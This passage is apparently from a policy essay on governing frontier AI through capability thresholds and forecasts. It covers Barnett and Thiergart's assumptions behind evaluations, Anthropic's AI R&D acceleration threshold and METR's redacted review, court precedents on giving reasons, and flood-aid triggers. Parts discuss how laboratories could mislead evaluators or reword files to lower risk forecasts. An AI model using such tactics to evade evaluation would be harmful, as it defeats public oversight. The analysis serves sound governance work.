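Companies publish the trigger and what follows from it, but they are often less open about why a test score is evidence of danger or safety. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions behind that step. To check an existing model, a company works out how the model could do harm, designs safer tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the company treats it as safe. That makes sense only if the company has thought of every important way to do harm, a model that fails the stand-in task can't do the harmful one, and the testers have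 brought out the model's full ability. A model that can't troubleshoot a failed experiment might still be dangerous in the hands of a group that has a skilled technician and needs help with something else.

The other seven assumptions are about models that don't exist yet. One is that some warning sign will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Suppose a laboratory runs its tests each time its training compute grows fourfold, and the dangerous ability takes twice as much compute to appear as the warning sign does. The tests are then two doublings apart, but the warning comes only one doubling ahead, so about half the time both would first appear between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart write that nobody has a method for predicting how far apart the warning sign and the ability will be, or whether there will be any gap.

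Another assumption is that testers can accurately forecast what later models will do. A capability threshold can therefore depend on a forecast, often one without the date, probability and exact wording that Abaluck asks for. According to Barnett and Thiergart, such forecasts had no track record in 2024, and there might be too few model generations to build one before models became dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify every assumption, except where publication would show attackers a new way to do harm. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. But Barnett and Thiergart think many assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own. Applied strictly, their rule could stop much frontier development immediately, and a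 regulator who didn't want that would be tempted to accept weak justifications.

Abaluck objects to capability thresholds partly because the abilities people measure may be poor proxies for danger, and a dangerous change may occur in an ability that nobody measures. His evaluators would have the same test scores, but they could also consider other evidence.

In early 2025, Painter worried that companies would publish long test reports that no skilled outsider read closely. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to make the tasks harder until it fails, and he thought company reports could easily end up only exploring what a model can do. Hard enough tasks were also becoming difficult to make. METR had built research tasks that took experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the experts had after two hours. Painter suggested that companies might need other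 evidence, such as how much their own researchers use AI. The public can't check such evidence as easily as a benchmark.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" all this.

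On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

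Anthropic had a good reason to act on an expectation, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished. Abaluck wants forecasts for the same reason. But as Zinner points out, the filing names no model and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration. An evaluator answering one of Abaluck's questions would at least have to give a probability for a defined outcome and date, so in this case the company's judgment was less open than a bare forecast would have been.

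METR studied the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, using internal data and interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Zinner, the evidence it could not discuss included forecasts for future models.

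Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. In the main benchmark analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. These figures show how much the answer depends on the method, but METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. It acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

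Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. People who fear a race between laboratories have some reason to accept that argument, even though it also suits the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

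The public still learned things from METR's review that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate for that indicator, but did not show readers how close the company was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

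METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It thought the report's own argument was inadequate. A staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. METR found these faults by examining the reasoning, and a track record would have exposed none of them because the conclusion was right.

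Meeting the threshold does not start a pause. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and publish risk reports for outside review. In its policy, it also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Abaluck's trigger would have a clearer consequence.

### Committees and the reasons they give

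A committee of experts can meet in public, and its members can explain their votes. In November 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that had done well in one large trial and failed in another. The FDA asked whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 for a different reason: it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. Critics could see that the FDA had not based its approval on the question it asked the committee, because the question and the votes were public.

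However, people are often wrong about why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

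*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

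Choosing between stockings or photographs gave people little reason to think hard. Researchers have tested more serious judgments by giving someone many cases to decide, calculating how much each fact affected the answers, and comparing the results with what the person says mattered. In a 1971 review of such work, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people tended to overstate the importance of minor facts and understate how much they relied on a few major ones.

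Committees can do the same. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami (2003) observed magistrates in two London courts, who usually sit in twos or threes, deciding whether to release defendants on bail. The law expects them to weigh many facts about the case. But Dhami could predict about nine in ten decisions at one court by checking whether the prosecution, an earlier court or the police had asked for or imposed restrictions. The magistrates may not have simply followed other people's lead, since prosecutors oppose bail more often in serious cases and magistrates who weighed everything would often agree with them. Still, someone who read only the official reasons would not have learned how well this simple rule predicted the decisions.

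Even when a committee's stated reasons don't describe how its members decided, the law gives some people the right to dispute them.

### Why public bodies have to give reasons

Courts look at whether an official's stated reasons support the decision, and rarely try to find out what the official was thinking. In the United States, a court can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency hasn't adequately explained it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court considered an agency's decision to drop a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had reasoned that drivers would detach the automatic belts, but it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The manufacturers' opponents could point out that omission because the agency had written down its reasoning. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental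 Rights likewise requires the EU's own authorities to give reasons for their decisions.

Courts also occasionally ask whether an agency's stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had reached the decision. An agency that defended a pause with an evaluator's rationale could face the same challenge if tests showed that the rationale had little to do with the forecast.

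American courts have already dealt with secret formulas. Houston's school district scored teachers by their pupils' test results, using a private company's software, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. They couldn't check the scores because the company kept its formula secret. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to proceed. The judge wrote that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the remedy for an unfair process might be to stop the district from using the scores in this way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a secretly calculated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Courts that followed this distinction would have less trouble with a forecast that started an inspection than with one that automatically imposed a pause.

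A published trigger of 10% explains why a forecast of 11% leads to a pause, but not why the forecast is 11%. If the explanation is in a sealed record, the regulator can check it and a judge might read it in private, but the laboratory can't correct a mistake in it. *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) suggests that an American court might object. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

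Much of what Abaluck would seal comes from the laboratory's own files, so the laboratory already has it. The agency could tell a laboratory which of its files had raised the forecast, and withhold only other companies' information and anything that would identify the evaluators. For the withheld material, the agency could follow the practice in some British national security cases, where a lawyer with security clearance reads the secret evidence and argues for the person who can't see it. The two can rarely discuss the case once the lawyer has read the evidence.

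A government doesn't always have to give its reasons before it acts. In 1908, the US Supreme Court allowed Chicago to destroy spoiled poultry without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterward. By the same logic, a forecast could automatically start a short pause if the agency had to explain within days why the pause should continue.

These protections mainly help whoever the government is restricting. If an evaluator wrongly forecasts a 1% risk and a pause ends, the laboratory has no reason to complain, and the people in danger may not be able to. An American court would require them to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a disaster that hasn't happened. They would also need to know what was in the sealed record. A regulator could partly address this by appointing someone to argue against every decision to let a laboratory resume.

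### Weather forecasts that release aid

Aid agencies already use probabilities to trigger action. In 2020, the United Nations had a plan to send aid to people along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before a flood. The agencies would prepare if a forecast about ten days ahead gave more than a 50% chance of a roughly one-in-five-year flood. They would act if a shorter-range forecast then showed the river rising far enough above its danger level. The first condition was met on July 4 and the second on July 11, and the UN's emergency fund provided $5.2 million.

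One of the agencies, the World Food Programme, sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not get the money.

All four parts of this decision procedure are open to inspection. The question is about the height or flow of a river at a named place. The ten-day forecast comes from a computer model that turns 51 weather forecasts, each from slightly different starting conditions, into river flows. The pooling rule is to count how many of the 51 show the flood, so 26 would give a probability of 51%. The plan lists the triggers, what each agency will do and how much money it will get. The Red Cross has similar plans, which also set out when to call off an action because the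 forecast has changed.

This precedent supports the view that officials can commit in advance to acting on a probability. It offers less support for keeping the evidence secret, since nobody gains much by hiding the state of a river. Flood forecasters can also run their model on past weather and compare its output with recorded floods. Twenty years of records should contain about four floods of this size at each place, whereas there are no records of AI disasters. Sending people money also doesn't change how high the river rises, so every flood forecast gets tested whether or not it triggers a payment.

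False flood alarms also do less damage. If the flood doesn't come, poor households have received $53 they can spend on something else, and few people would want to take the agency to court. A laboratory that stops work by mistake loses far more. Unlike a river, a laboratory can also change the evidence about itself by changing what it writes in its files.

### What an agency could disclose

An agency that uses AI forecasts does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing one number. Each disclosure has its own benefits and costs:

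| Disclosure | What it reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording and trigger | Which disasters count, and what forecast stops work | No trade secrets, but a laboratory may plan work that falls just outside the question |
| Pooling rule | How much one evaluator can change the result | A laboratory learns how many evaluators it has to mislead |
| Individual forecasts | Whether the evaluators disagree, and by how much | A sudden change may alert rivals or thieves, and a laboratory can learn what moves each evaluator |
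| Track records | Calibration and shared errors on events with known outcomes | Some outcomes are secret, such as the scores of unreleased models, and detailed records may help a laboratory identify the evaluators |
| Rationales | Facts and assumptions that others can dispute | They may contain research methods, security weaknesses or ways to cause a disaster |
| Test access for auditors | Which files change a forecast, and whether related forecasts are consistent | Auditors see trade secrets, and a leak of their results would teach a laboratory how to lower its forecast |

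Publishing the question, trigger and pooling rule takes so little effort that an agency would need an unusual reason to keep them secret. A laboratory might exploit the pooling rule, but not easily. With five evaluators, it would have to mislead three to keep the median forecast low and all five to keep the maximum low.

Publishing individual forecasts could help laboratories manipulate them. If an agency published them every day, a laboratory could reword one research note and see whether the next day's forecasts fell. Auditors would use the same kind of test to find out which files matter, but the laboratory would be using it to make its work look safer. Publishing the forecasts six months late would prevent most of this and still let outsiders look for patterns. A laboratory under a pause would need to see them much sooner, perhaps once, at the start of the pause.

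Abaluck proposes large fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges for laboratories that hide important information. He also wants regular audits to check that the evaluators receive complete files. These measures would work better against a laboratory that deleted a test result than against one that described the result in more reassuring words.

The agency could write different versions of each rationale for different readers. Auditors would get the full text, the laboratory everything that didn't expose another company or the evaluators, and the public a summary. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss is a useful model for the summary, because readers who know what kind of evidence is missing can judge how much they are taking on trust. Anthropic decided what to redact under METR's agreement, but an agency with legal powers could decide for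 itself after hearing the laboratory's objections.
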